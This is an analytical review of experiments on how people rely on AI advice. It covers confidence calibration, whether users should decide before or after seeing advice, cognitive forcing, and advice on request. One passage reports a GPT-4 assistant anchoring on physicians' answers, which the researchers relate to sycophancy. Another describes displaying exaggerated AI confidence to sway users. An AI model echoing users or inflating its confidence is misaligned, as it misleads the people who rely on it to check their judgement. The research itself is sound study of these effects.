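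Because of this, a model that declines to answer when it is unsure also withholds many right answers. In one of the paper's examples, a model that is wrong on 25% of questions has to withhold more than half of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. Most leading models rarely decline to answer, so they give more wrong answers and leave their users to do more of the checking.

### How sure users are of themselves

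People are more willing to take advice when they doubt their own answer. Cohen and colleagues measured this with 27 students who solved visual puzzles, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. Students adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% when it was highest.

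The researchers added this exploratory analysis afterwards, and the group of students was small. It shows that confidence was related to switching, but not whether the confident students were right to keep their first answers. Across all students, only 37% of first answers were correct, while average confidence was 3.7 out of 5.

People with little skill at a task tend to overestimate themselves, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. *Knowing About Knowing* treats this illusion of competence as a cause of poor reliance on AI and tests a tutorial meant to correct it. Ma and colleagues point out that the tutorial mainly addressed people's view of their overall ability, while people need to judge in each case whether to rely on the AI. In the earlier table, correcting someone's overall view would lower their confidence from 90% to 70% on every case. They would then do as well as the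 AI, but no better.

In the experiment by Ma and colleagues with 94 people, a person's expected calibration error correlated with both underreliance (0.40) and overreliance (0.34) on the AI. This doesn't show that poor calibration caused poor reliance, because both measures also depend on skill. Someone who often gets the task wrong will tend to look overconfident and will also give more wrong final answers. Each person also made only 20 decisions, and estimating one person's calibration often takes 100 or more.

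The researchers also looked at individual answers, calling them mismatched if the person was confident and wrong or unsure and right. When people disagreed with the AI, mismatched answers led to more errors. This is almost inevitable, because people tend to keep answers they feel sure of and abandon ones they doubt. Even perfect calibration wouldn't remove all the mismatches. A calibrated person who feels 60% sure is right 60% of the time, and if 60% counts as unsure, all of those right answers are mismatches.

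### Teaching users to judge themselves

Ma and colleagues tried three ways to make people's self-confidence more accurate:

- In "Think the Opposite", people had to name the features of a case that favoured the other answer, and the most likely reason they could be wrong, before they rated their confidence.
- In "Thinking in Bets", they could stake coins from a bonus account on each prediction.
- In "Calibration Status Feedback", they learned after each prediction whether they had been right, overconfident or underconfident. After a batch of predictions, they also saw a chart of their accuracy at each level of confidence.

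The researchers first compared these methods without any AI. Thinking of the opposite and feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy, while betting didn't clearly help. People found thinking of the opposite more demanding and liked it less.

In another experiment, where people received AI advice, calibrating their self-confidence improved their performance and reduced underreliance, but not overreliance. That fits the example of the user who is 90% sure and overrules a better AI. Such a user mainly needs to learn that they are wrong more often than they think, which makes them more willing to accept both right and wrong advice. To resist wrong advice, they also have to recognise when they know better than the AI.

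Feedback requires right answers, which are easy to supply for old census records but often come late or never in medicine and lending. In those fields, a training session with past cases may be more realistic than feedback at work.

### Catching the AI's confidence

Calibrating the AI and the user separately may not be enough, because the AI's confidence can change the user's. People who make decisions together tend to become similarly confident, and *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this also happens with an AI. In the study, 270 people made 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right on 80% of its cases, and its average confidence was also 80%. Participants always rated their confidence before seeing the AI's prediction for that case.

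During the rounds with the AI, people's average confidence moved closer to the AI's. It was still closer afterwards than at the start, although their accuracy hadn't changed. When people learned after every case whether they had been right, the effect was weaker and there was no clear sign that it lasted. No group worked without an AI throughout, so practice could explain some of the change.

These people were right only about 64% of the time working alone, so 80% confidence was too high for them, even though it matched the AI's accuracy. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), the shift worsened calibration for the majority who were already overconfident.

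That paper reports an experiment based on the same idea. If people pick up confidence from an AI, a more cautious AI could teach them to be more cautious. The experimenters asked 300 novices to judge how likely white blood cells were to be blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Participants first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, and finally judged 120 cells on their own.

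One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were much more cautious than its accuracy justified. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, most of them close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts. The group with the cautious AI reduced its own calibration error from 0.063 to 0.041, while the error in the other groups stayed at roughly 0.065.

When people in the cautious group gave a 90% probability that a cell was a blast, the cell actually was one about 68% of the time at first and about 77% at the end. Their Brier score fell from about 0.255 to 0.223. Half of the cells were blasts, so at first these people would have scored slightly better by answering 50% every time.

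An AI that is nearly always right has to report very high confidence to be calibrated, so its confidence is a bad example for someone who is right 70% of the time. The cautious AI seems to have taught people mainly to make all their estimates less confident. They became slightly better at telling the two kinds of cell apart, but the experiment didn't find a clear difference between them and the other groups on this measure.

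Advice can make people more confident in themselves even when it comes without a confidence score. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party, and randomly gave some of them a plan by ChatGPT. Those who received one became more confident in the AI and in themselves. In an earlier experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's plan. The researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan, and people who relied on the AI wrote more detailed plans but tended not to notice the missing step.

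Cohen and colleagues found something similar with their visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised students' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but left their confidence about the same. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

### Calibrated figures that still mislead

Even a perfectly calibrated AI can give confidence figures that lead a sensible user to the wrong decision. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved this for a user who follows a reasonable rule. If the user would treat a patient at a certain level of confidence, they would also treat the patient if they or the AI were more confident.

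The problem is that an AI can be calibrated over all patients without being calibrated for the patients about whom the doctor feels sure, or for those about whom the doctor has doubts. Suppose a doctor has to decide which of 200 patients to treat. The table shows how many of them would benefit:

| | AI gives 40% | AI gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is doubtful | 12 of 60 (20%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
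| Doctor is confident | 28 of 40 (70%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients in its first column benefit and 60 of the 100 in its second. The doctor's confidence is also slightly informative, because 52 of the 100 patients they feel confident about benefit, compared with 48 of the others. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to treat a patient when either the doctor or the AI is confident, but not when both are, which gives the right decision for 148 of the 200 patients. No doctor would sensibly adopt such a rule. A doctor who follows the reasonable rule can make the right decision for at most 136, by treating everyone except the patients whom both doubt.

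Real cases are probably milder than this, but they can arise when the doctor has information that the AI lacks, such as how ill the patient looks. The AI's 60% then averages over patients who look well and patients who look ill, so the right figure for this patient could be quite different.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose that the AI's confidence should be "human-aligned", meaning that the true probability should never fall when the user's confidence or the AI's rises. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the AI would then give 20% or 90% when the doctor was doubtful, and 70% or 40% when the doctor was confident. If the alignment is perfect, some sensible rule is always as good as the best possible policy.

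The proof doesn't guarantee that users will find that rule. The researchers also analysed data from four decision tasks, and people seemed to decide better on the tasks where the AI's confidence was more closely aligned with their own. But those tasks could have differed in other ways too. In practice, users would also have to give their own judgement before seeing the adjusted figure, because the adjustment depends on how confident they are.

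### Displays that exaggerate

If users misread accurate figures, a designer could try showing them inaccurate ones. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used data from thousands of decisions to build a model of how people respond to advice. The model predicted whether a person would change their answer and by how much. The researchers then searched for the display that would lead to the best final answers, using a formula that raises the AI's confidence in whichever answer it favours:

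log(displayed odds) = *α* × log(original odds) + *β*

For example, with *α* and *β* both equal to 1, an AI that is 80% confident would appear 92% confident, and no displayed confidence would be below 73%. The search favoured strong exaggeration of this kind.

The researchers tested exaggerated confidence on the four tasks (paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes) from the earlier experiments with "human" and "AI" advice. The advice again came from averaging other people's answers, and its confidence was roughly calibrated before they exaggerated it. This raised accuracy in nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, exaggeration improved final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities.

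In all four tasks, the advice was more accurate than the people who received it. It was right on about 90% of the paintings, compared with 64% for people on their own. Following it more often would therefore tend to help them, just as the exaggerating AI in the earlier table helped the overconfident user. But that AI made the calibrated user do worse. Displaying exaggerated confidence also makes an AI's wrong answers more persuasive, and would probably do harm if the AI were less accurate than its users.

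Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display can mislead people and say the method isn't suitable for practical use. They didn't study how people would respond over time. Users who discovered that "92%" meant 80% could start to discount every figure, even when the AI's actual confidence was very high.

The best way to display an AI's confidence can depend on the purpose. In the blood-cell experiment, the cautious display improved people's calibration, so they judged their own certainty better when they later worked alone. The exaggerated display improved their accuracy while they had the AI's advice, because it led them to follow good advice.

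### Three interventions with 400 people

Language model developers can also try to improve reliance without showing a confidence figure. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three interventions with 400 online workers. Participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was bad.

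A control group saw the unaltered advice with a short explanation. A second group saw the advice with an added reminder to verify the information. A third group saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. The last group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, or left out the final step of the calculation, so they had to work out what it recommended.

The table shows results for reasoning questions where the person and the AI initially disagreed. The ratio compares how often people followed helpful advice with how often they followed unhelpful advice, so a ratio of 1 means they couldn't tell the two apart.

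| | Followed helpful advice | Kept their own answer when the advice was no better | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Highlighting words and leaving the answer unstated both reduced overreliance. People in these groups also followed less of the helpful advice, although this drop could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio, and the evidence for it is weak because Bo and colleagues made twelve such comparisons across the two tasks without correcting for their number. None of the interventions improved the ratio for the bean jars, and none significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers in either task.

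When the advice on the bean jars left out the final calculation, the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, probably because some didn't think the calculation was worth the effort.

Unsurprisingly, these interventions did little to help people tell good advice from bad. The reminder was the same for right and wrong advice, so it could help only by making people check more carefully, and they may stop noticing it after many repetitions. The highlighting varied from case to case, but it marked words the model had given a low probability. A word may get a low probability because a synonym is also likely, even when the model's confidence in the answer is high, and a wrong answer may consist of high-probability words.

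People's own confidence was no better a guide to whether they had been right to follow or reject the advice. On the reasoning questions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. The reminder was the only intervention in which people who followed bad advice gained less confidence than those who followed good advice.

Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, used the two-stage flow, partly because the researchers expected people who saw the advice straight away to be less engaged and to rely on it too much. The interventions could therefore have different effects on people who ask a chatbot before thinking about the question.

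## Deciding first and seeing the advice afterwards

Recording an answer first gives people something to compare with the AI's advice, but it can make them stick to that answer even when the advice is good. Several trials have compared this approach with showing the advice before people decide, and their results conflict.

### Why people discount advice

In judge-advisor experiments, people usually decide first and see the advice afterwards, and they tend to give the advice too little weight. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) calls this egocentric discounting. According to *Seeking advice*, averaging one's own estimate with the advice usually works best, but people only sometimes combine the two.

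More advice doesn't solve the problem. Yaniv et al. (2012) report that people give about the same total weight to two, four or eight other opinions.

The cost of discounting depends on how good the advice is. Suppose someone's estimates of distances are typically off by 10 km, and they give advice a weight of 0.3, as in the earlier example about two cities. If their errors and the advisor's are independent and don't lean in one direction, the typical error of the final estimate is:

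√((0.7 × 10)² + (0.3 × advisor's typical error)²)

| Weight given to the advice | Advisor typically off by 10 km | Advisor typically off by 5 km |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.6 km | 7.2 km |
| 0.5 (averaging) | 7.1 km | 5.6 km |
| 0.8 | 8.2 km | 4.5 km |
| 1 (copying the advice) | 10 km | 5 km |

Discounting advice adds only half a kilometre to the error when the advisor is as accurate as the person. When the advisor is twice as accurate, the person ends up 7.2 km off, whereas copying the advice would have left them 5 km off. Discounting can therefore do more harm when the advice comes from an AI that is much more accurate than the person.

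*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends the habit of giving advice little weight. People in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but in the rest of life being too trusting can end very badly. This defence is weaker for a tool whose accuracy someone has measured, although many users don't know how accurate it is.

Changing an answer also has drawbacks. Fogliato and colleagues point to research on sunk costs and on people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms what they already think. They also cite a study in which people who reversed a decision regretted it more, even though the reversals improved the results. Someone who has finished a case also has to return to it to consider the advice, much like resuming a task after an interruption.

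### Cognitive forcing

Early evidence favoured deciding first. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), online workers estimated how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), the workers were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. Fogliato and colleagues call the improvement marginal.

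In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) proposed that deciding first might help because, they suspected, people rarely think through each piece of AI advice and instead settle on a general rule about whether to follow the AI. Medicine already used cognitive forcing to counter similar shortcuts, with checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and other steps that make doctors think at the moment of decision.

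To test this on AI advice, the researchers showed pictures of meals to 199 online workers. The workers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and explained its suggested replacements. In the two ordinary designs, this advice appeared with the picture. In the three forcing designs, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the advice.

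| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but much of it remained. When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs still did much worse than people without AI. Their overall accuracy was also no better than that of people who saw the advice immediately, so they must have relied less on correct advice too.

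This experiment provides little evidence about deciding first in particular. Its figures combine all three forcing designs, Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, and each person tried only two of the designs in the study. Later papers, including those by Fogliato and colleagues and by Agudo and colleagues, nonetheless cite it as evidence that deciding first reduces overreliance.

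The researchers also split participants by need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among people high in this trait, forcing reduced the share who picked the AI's wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people high in the trait also got the whole swap right more often with forcing (11% compared with 2%), while the others showed no clear improvement. Buçinca and colleagues worry that such designs could widen the gap between people who like to think hard and people who don't.

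That worry goes a little beyond the data. People low in need for cognition also got much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, improving from 9% to 26%, almost as much as people high in it (8% to 29%). The high group, who benefited most, trusted and preferred the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the low group rated both about the same.

### Wrong advice after a first answer

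The clearest evidence for deciding first comes from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Yan randomly assigned 240 student teachers at a Chinese university to three groups and analysed the results of 218. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, participants chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched an expert panel's.

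In one scenario, a student rarely speaks in class but takes notes, finishes tasks and participates in other ways. The good advice was not to treat silence as a lack of engagement, while the misleading advice was to treat it as one and to call on students at random. GPT-4 drafted all the advice, and the researcher edited it so that both kinds sounded equally professional. Half of the advice each person saw was misleading.

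| | Decided first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied both parts of the misleading advice | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right answer after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

The people who saw the advice first also got a message after answering that invited them to reread the scenario and keep or change their answer. The advantage of deciding first therefore doesn't come simply from answering twice. People who worked without AI did about as well as those who decided first and then saw misleading advice, and better than those who saw misleading advice first.

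People who decided first changed their answers much more often after good advice than after misleading advice, which suggests that they weighed it with some care. Misleading advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in 10.3% of all cases, and good advice turned a wrong answer into a right one in 19.5%. These figures and the final scores imply that their first answers were right between 46% and 64% of the time. They therefore gave up a right first answer after misleading advice in roughly 16–23% of cases, and corrected a wrong one after good advice in roughly 36–54%.

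The experiments by Agudo and colleagues seem to support deciding first just as strongly. In the smaller one, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the last case its rating contradicted the witnesses. One group judged each case before confirming or changing the AI's rating, and the other group judged it afterwards. In the last case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it.

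But the 66.2% comes from people who hadn't yet seen any advice on the case. When they then had to confirm or change the AI's rating, only 43.2% gave the right one, so many people abandoned a correct answer after seeing that the AI's rating was different. In the other group, 34.2% gave the right rating at this step, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The larger experiment gave 260 people nine cases, and the AI's rating was wrong in three. With the AI's rating on the screen, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right on all three, compared with 29.5% of the others.

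### Professionals who kept their first answers

By contrast, the 8 veterinary radiologists at Mars who used the two-stage flow changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers. Even when their answers disagreed with the AI, they changed only about 5% of them.

The 11 radiologists in the one-stage flow marked a finding as present in 71% of the cases where the AI had flagged it, compared with 65% in the two-stage flow. This difference is only weak evidence by itself (*p* = 0.07). But Fogliato and colleagues also compared findings just below and just above the 60% cut-off for the red triangles. Such findings differ little, so a sudden jump in the radiologists' answers at the cut-off would suggest that they were responding to the triangle.

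| AI confidence | Marked as present, one-stage | Marked as present, two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no triangle) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (triangle) | 48% | 40% |

The jump was much larger in the one-stage flow, and the difference was statistically clear. The smaller jump in the two-stage flow probably had other causes as well, since those radiologists changed so few answers after seeing the triangles.

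The revisions also give a rough estimate of the flags' overall effect. In the two-stage flow, the AI flagged about 1,160 findings, and the radiologists changed 47 of these from absent to present. Subtracting those changes from the final total implies that they had marked about 61% of the flagged findings as present before seeing any flags. If the two groups were otherwise similar, the flags raised this share by about 4 percentage points in the two-stage flow and about 10 in the one-stage flow.

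Ignoring the AI did not make the radiologists more accurate. Across all findings, they were right 90% of the time in the two-stage flow and 91% in the one-stage flow, while the AI alone was right 94% of the time. Radiologists who decided first said the AI had helped with 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. They also gave it lower ratings for speeding up their work, even though their median time per image was 139 seconds, compared with 152 seconds in the one-stage flow. Times varied widely between radiologists.

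The one-stage radiologists may have taken disagreements more seriously. When they marked a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they asked for a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the two-stage flow. These figures are uncertain because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. A recorded first answer lets people compare their own judgment with the advice, but the two-stage radiologists often spent very little time looking at the AI's output.

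### A trial in which overreliance rose

Deciding first can also make people follow wrong advice more often. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw the grades and background of 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 of them and wrong about 4.

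People in the two-stage flow ended up agreeing with the wrong predictions more often than people in the one-stage flow. Spillner and colleagues report a difference of 0.46 on a log-odds scale (*p* = 0.001), so the odds of agreeing were about 1.6 times as high. If half of the people in the one-stage flow accepted a particular wrong prediction, about 61% of those in the two-stage flow would.

When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people switched to its answer 35% of the time, far more often than the veterinary radiologists did. The researchers had expected that people who didn't care about an imaginary task might stick to their first choice. They suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's advice. Alternatively, people may have taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. The trial didn't test either explanation.

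Spillner and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work in which deciding first improved performance, and they wrongly list the veterinary trial as an example. Accuracy in that trial was slightly lower in the two-stage flow.

### When the AI follows the user

With a chatbot, the order of steps can affect the AI's answer as well as the user's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its conclusions with the physician's, and criticise both. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group wrote down their answers first, then pasted them into the chat with the case.

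Two doctors who didn't know where the answers came from graded them on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Scores averaged 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second. Physicians in the AI-second group scored 75% on their first answers, which they gave without AI.

The paper gives three scores for the AI alone: 87% in the results, 89.5% in the discussion and 90% in the abstract. The 87% is described as an average and the 89.5% as a median, so the 90% is probably the median rounded up. The physicians' scores are averages, so 87% is the better figure to compare with them. It comes from 30 of the AI's answers and wasn't significantly different from either group's score.

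The 3-point difference between the two orders could also be due to chance. The plausible range runs from about 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first to about 2 points against it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. But those who saw it second still gained a lot from the advice. Their scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so they were much more willing to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists.

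One reason the AI-second group didn't do better may be that the AI's opinion wasn't independent of the physician's. The researchers had told the AI to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but those answers were already in the chat. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of the cases where the physician's answers were already in the chat, but in only 3% of those where they weren't. For the next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

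Everett and colleagues call this anchoring by the AI and relate it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers thought of the comparison after reading the transcripts and the sample covers only two of the six cases, but the gap between 48% and 3% is too large to dismiss easily.

An AI that copies its user is less helpful in two ways. In the earlier 100-case example, the user is right on 70 cases and the AI on 80, with independent errors. Suppose the AI now copies the user's answer 40% of the time and otherwise answers as before:

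| | Independent AI | AI that copies 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where only the AI is right | 24 | 14.4 |
| Best possible result for the user and AI together | 94 | 84.4 |
| Cases where the user and AI agree | 62 | 77.2 |
| Share of those agreed answers that are right | 90% | 80% |

An AI that tends to copy the user's answer corrects fewer of the user's mistakes, and its agreement is weaker evidence that the user is right. A user who doesn't know about the copying will be too confident whenever the AI agrees.

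Software can fairly easily keep the user's answer from influencing the model's analysis. It can send the case to the model without the answer, save the analysis, and only then have the model compare the two. The radiology tools described earlier don't have this problem because they work from the image and aren't given what the radiologist wrote. But when someone tells an ordinary chatbot "I think it's pneumonia, do you agree?", they have decided first, and the chatbot may just repeat their opinion.

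### When deciding first pays

In several of these trials, deciding first helped people when the advice was wrong and cost them something when it was right. Which effect matters more depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *g* the accuracy that people gain from deciding first when the advice is wrong, and *l* the accuracy they lose when it is right. The overall change in accuracy is:

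*eg* − (1 − *e*)*l*

Deciding first improves accuracy if this is greater than zero. Rearranging gives the break-even error rate:

*e* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

In the experiment with student teachers, *g* was 16.2 percentage points (53.5 − 37.3) and *l* was 1.0 (66.2 − 65.2). The break-even rate is 1.0 / 17.2, or about 6%.

The veterinary trial gives a very different break-even rate. On findings where the researchers expected experts to agree about the right answer, when the AI was wrong, radiologists were right 66% of the time in the two-stage flow and 62% in the one-stage flow. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time in the two-stage flow and 96% in the one-stage flow. So *g* is 4 percentage points and *l* is 2, which makes the break-even rate 33%.

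Buçinca and colleagues don't report how forcing affected accuracy when the AI was right, but we can estimate it from their other figures. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on those meals and by 1 point overall. If it lowered accuracy on the other meals by *l* points, then 0.25 × 19 − 0.75*l* = 1, so *l* is about 5.

| Trial | Gain when the AI was wrong | Loss when it was right | Break-even error rate | AI's actual error rate |
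|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | 16.2 points | 1.0 point | 6% | 50% |
| Buçinca and colleagues (three forcing designs) | 19 points | about 5 points | about 20% | 25% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 4 points | 2 points | 33% | 6% (all findings) |

These rates explain why deciding first raised overall accuracy among the student teachers, made almost no difference to the online workers and did not help the radiologists. Based on the radiologists' figures, deciding first would lower their accuracy by about 1.6 points if the AI were wrong 6% of the time (0.06 × 4 − 0.94 × 2).

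However, the break-even rates are very uncertain. For the student teachers, the rate depends almost entirely on the small loss under good advice. After adjusting for how well participants had done on earlier questions, Yan's analysis implies a loss of roughly 4 or 5 points instead of 1, which would put the break-even rate at about 20%. The data are also compatible with a loss of about 12 points, which would put the rate above 40%, or with a small gain, in which case deciding first would always be better. Yan points out that the experiment wasn't designed to show that the two orders are equally good when the advice is right.

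The radiologists' figures are no more certain. When the AI was wrong, their gain of 4 points from deciding first has a standard error of about 4.5, so deciding first may not have helped them at all. Because the published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, the break-even rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 50%, even before allowing for chance.

The formula also treats *g* and *l* as fixed, but both probably depend on the error rate. People who see an AI fail half the time may grow suspicious of it whether or not they decide first. If it fails only once in fifty cases, they may stop checking, and deciding first could then protect them more than it did in these trials. At that 2% error rate, deciding first breaks even only if the gain under wrong advice is 49 times the loss under right advice. Each of the three trials used one AI with one error rate, so their results can't be used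 to determine how *g* and *l* would change.

Some errors do more harm than others, so accuracy isn't always the right goal. If the mistakes people make after wrong advice are five times as harmful as those they make after right advice, the radiologists' break-even rate falls from 33% to 9%, because 2 / (5 × 4 + 2) is about 0.09. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid missing cancers could therefore reasonably ask its radiologists to decide first, even if this slightly increased total errors.

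### Why the trials disagree

The break-even rate can explain why deciding first improved overall accuracy in one trial and not in another, but not why people who decided first followed wrong advice less often in some trials and more often in another.

| Trial | Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Wrong advice per person | Reliance on wrong advice after deciding first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
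| Fogliato and colleagues | Veterinary radiologists | 6% | about 80 findings | Possibly lower |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Online workers | 25% | 3 meals per design | Lower (three forcing designs) |
| Spillner and colleagues | Online participants | 27% | 4 students | Higher |
| Agudo and colleagues, smaller experiment | Online participants | 33% | 1 criminal case | No clear difference |
| Agudo and colleagues, larger experiment | Online participants | 33% | 3 criminal cases | No clear difference |
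| Yan | Student teachers | 50% | 6 scenarios | Much lower |

The share of wrong advice doesn't explain the pattern. The online workers judging meals and the people predicting student dropouts saw almost the same share, but the results went in opposite directions.

The task probably matters more. In the classroom scenarios, the text contained evidence against the misleading advice, such as the quiet student's notes and finished work. In the meal task, people could see the starchy ingredient that the AI had missed. Someone who had already studied the case had a fair chance of spotting these mistakes. With the student records, people couldn't tell from the data that the AI's prediction was wrong, because a student with decent grades may still drop out. Their first answers were little more than guesses, so they may have had good reason to give them up.

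The criminal cases may still fit this explanation, even though the witnesses clearly contradicted the AI. Everyone in those experiments read the witness statements before the AI's rating appeared, including the group that was supposed to see the AI first. Many people in that group had probably formed an opinion by then without being asked. The two groups differed mainly in whether they had recorded a judgement, so the comparison measures the effect of writing an answer down more than the effect of thinking before seeing the advice. On this reading, most of the effect of deciding first comes from the thinking, though no trial has tested thinking and recording separately.

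Expertise alone doesn't explain the conflict. The veterinary radiologists almost never changed their answers, while the physicians working with GPT-4 often did, and usually for the better. But the two groups also received very different advice. The radiologists got a list of percentages for 33 findings, without reasons, after they had finished with the image. The physicians got an analysis that compared their diagnoses with the AI's and explained the case for and against each, and they then had to revise their answers or keep them. Professionals may be more willing to change their answers when a second opinion gives reasons and addresses their own judgment.

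The stakes were low in every study, since no real patient, defendant or student depended on the answers. Results from the veterinary trial suggest that stakes may matter. For findings that would need immediate care, the radiologists marked 67% of the AI's flags in the one-stage flow and 65% in the two-stage flow. For less serious findings, the shares were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have examined the dangerous findings carefully regardless of the AI's advice, which would leave less for the two-stage flow to improve. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their results, so it needs a separate test.

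Some of the disagreement could be due to chance. The veterinary trial had only 8 people in the two-stage flow, and the physicians' trial had enough cases to detect a difference of 10 points but not one of 3. Adding participants doesn't help much if they all see the same few errors. The 298 people predicting dropouts saw the same four wrong predictions, so the increase in overreliance could reflect something peculiar about those four students. Yan's result is less vulnerable to this problem because it persisted when the analysis left out each of the 12 scenarios in turn.

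The trials also define overreliance differently, and the definition can change the conclusion even within one experiment. In the meal task, forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% when it was defined as picking the AI's wrong ingredient. When the definition also required choosing the AI's top replacement for that ingredient, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

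In the criminal cases, a strict count, which includes only people who agreed with the AI's wrong rating, misses most of the harm. Of the 74 people who judged first in the smaller experiment, only 10 accepted the wrong rating, 32 gave the right one, and 32 chose "medium". Those who chose "medium" neither followed the AI nor trusted the witnesses. The wrong advice had made them less accurate even though they didn't agree with it.

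## Designs between the two flows

The one-stage and two-stage flows show advice on every case. Other designs show it only when users ask for it or their answer differs from the AI's, offer evidence or questions instead of an answer, or let software decide how much help to give.

### Advice on request

People who choose when to see advice can save it for the cases they find hard. Kokje and colleagues tested this in their face-matching follow-up, in which people living in Germany judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. Participants knew it could be wrong but not how often, and they got no feedback.

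In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict ("match" or "mismatch") beside half of the 160 pairs. For the other half, they had to press a key to see it, which they did 26.5% of the time. Their overall accuracy was about the same either way. When they had to request the verdict, they did slightly worse if the AI was right and slightly better if it was wrong. The improvement on wrong verdicts could be due to chance, because each block of 40 pairs contained only three of them.

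People followed the advice more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. The researchers think that people asked when they were undecided and so had little basis for rejecting a wrong verdict. When people didn't ask, they avoided the AI's mistakes but also missed verdicts that would have corrected their own. These comparisons are less reliable than the overall result, because people chose which pairs to ask about and those pairs were probably harder.

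In another experiment, 77 people saw the AI's verdict on every pair. For half of the pairs, they could also ask for the similarity percentage behind it, knowing that anything above 60% counted as a match. They asked for it on 12% of the pairs with a right verdict and 20% of those with a wrong one, so asking was a weak sign that the verdict was wrong. But right verdicts were so common that the AI was still right about 88% of the time when people asked. Those who asked were less likely to follow the verdict, which mostly meant rejecting right verdicts.

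Help on request may also slow learning. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes an experiment in which some chess students could ask an AI for help whenever they liked, while for others the system decided when to help. Those who could ask learned less than half as much. Knowledge at Wharton reports gains of 30% for them and 64% for the others. These students knew they were relying on the AI too much, yet asked for more help over time.

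### Advice only on disagreement

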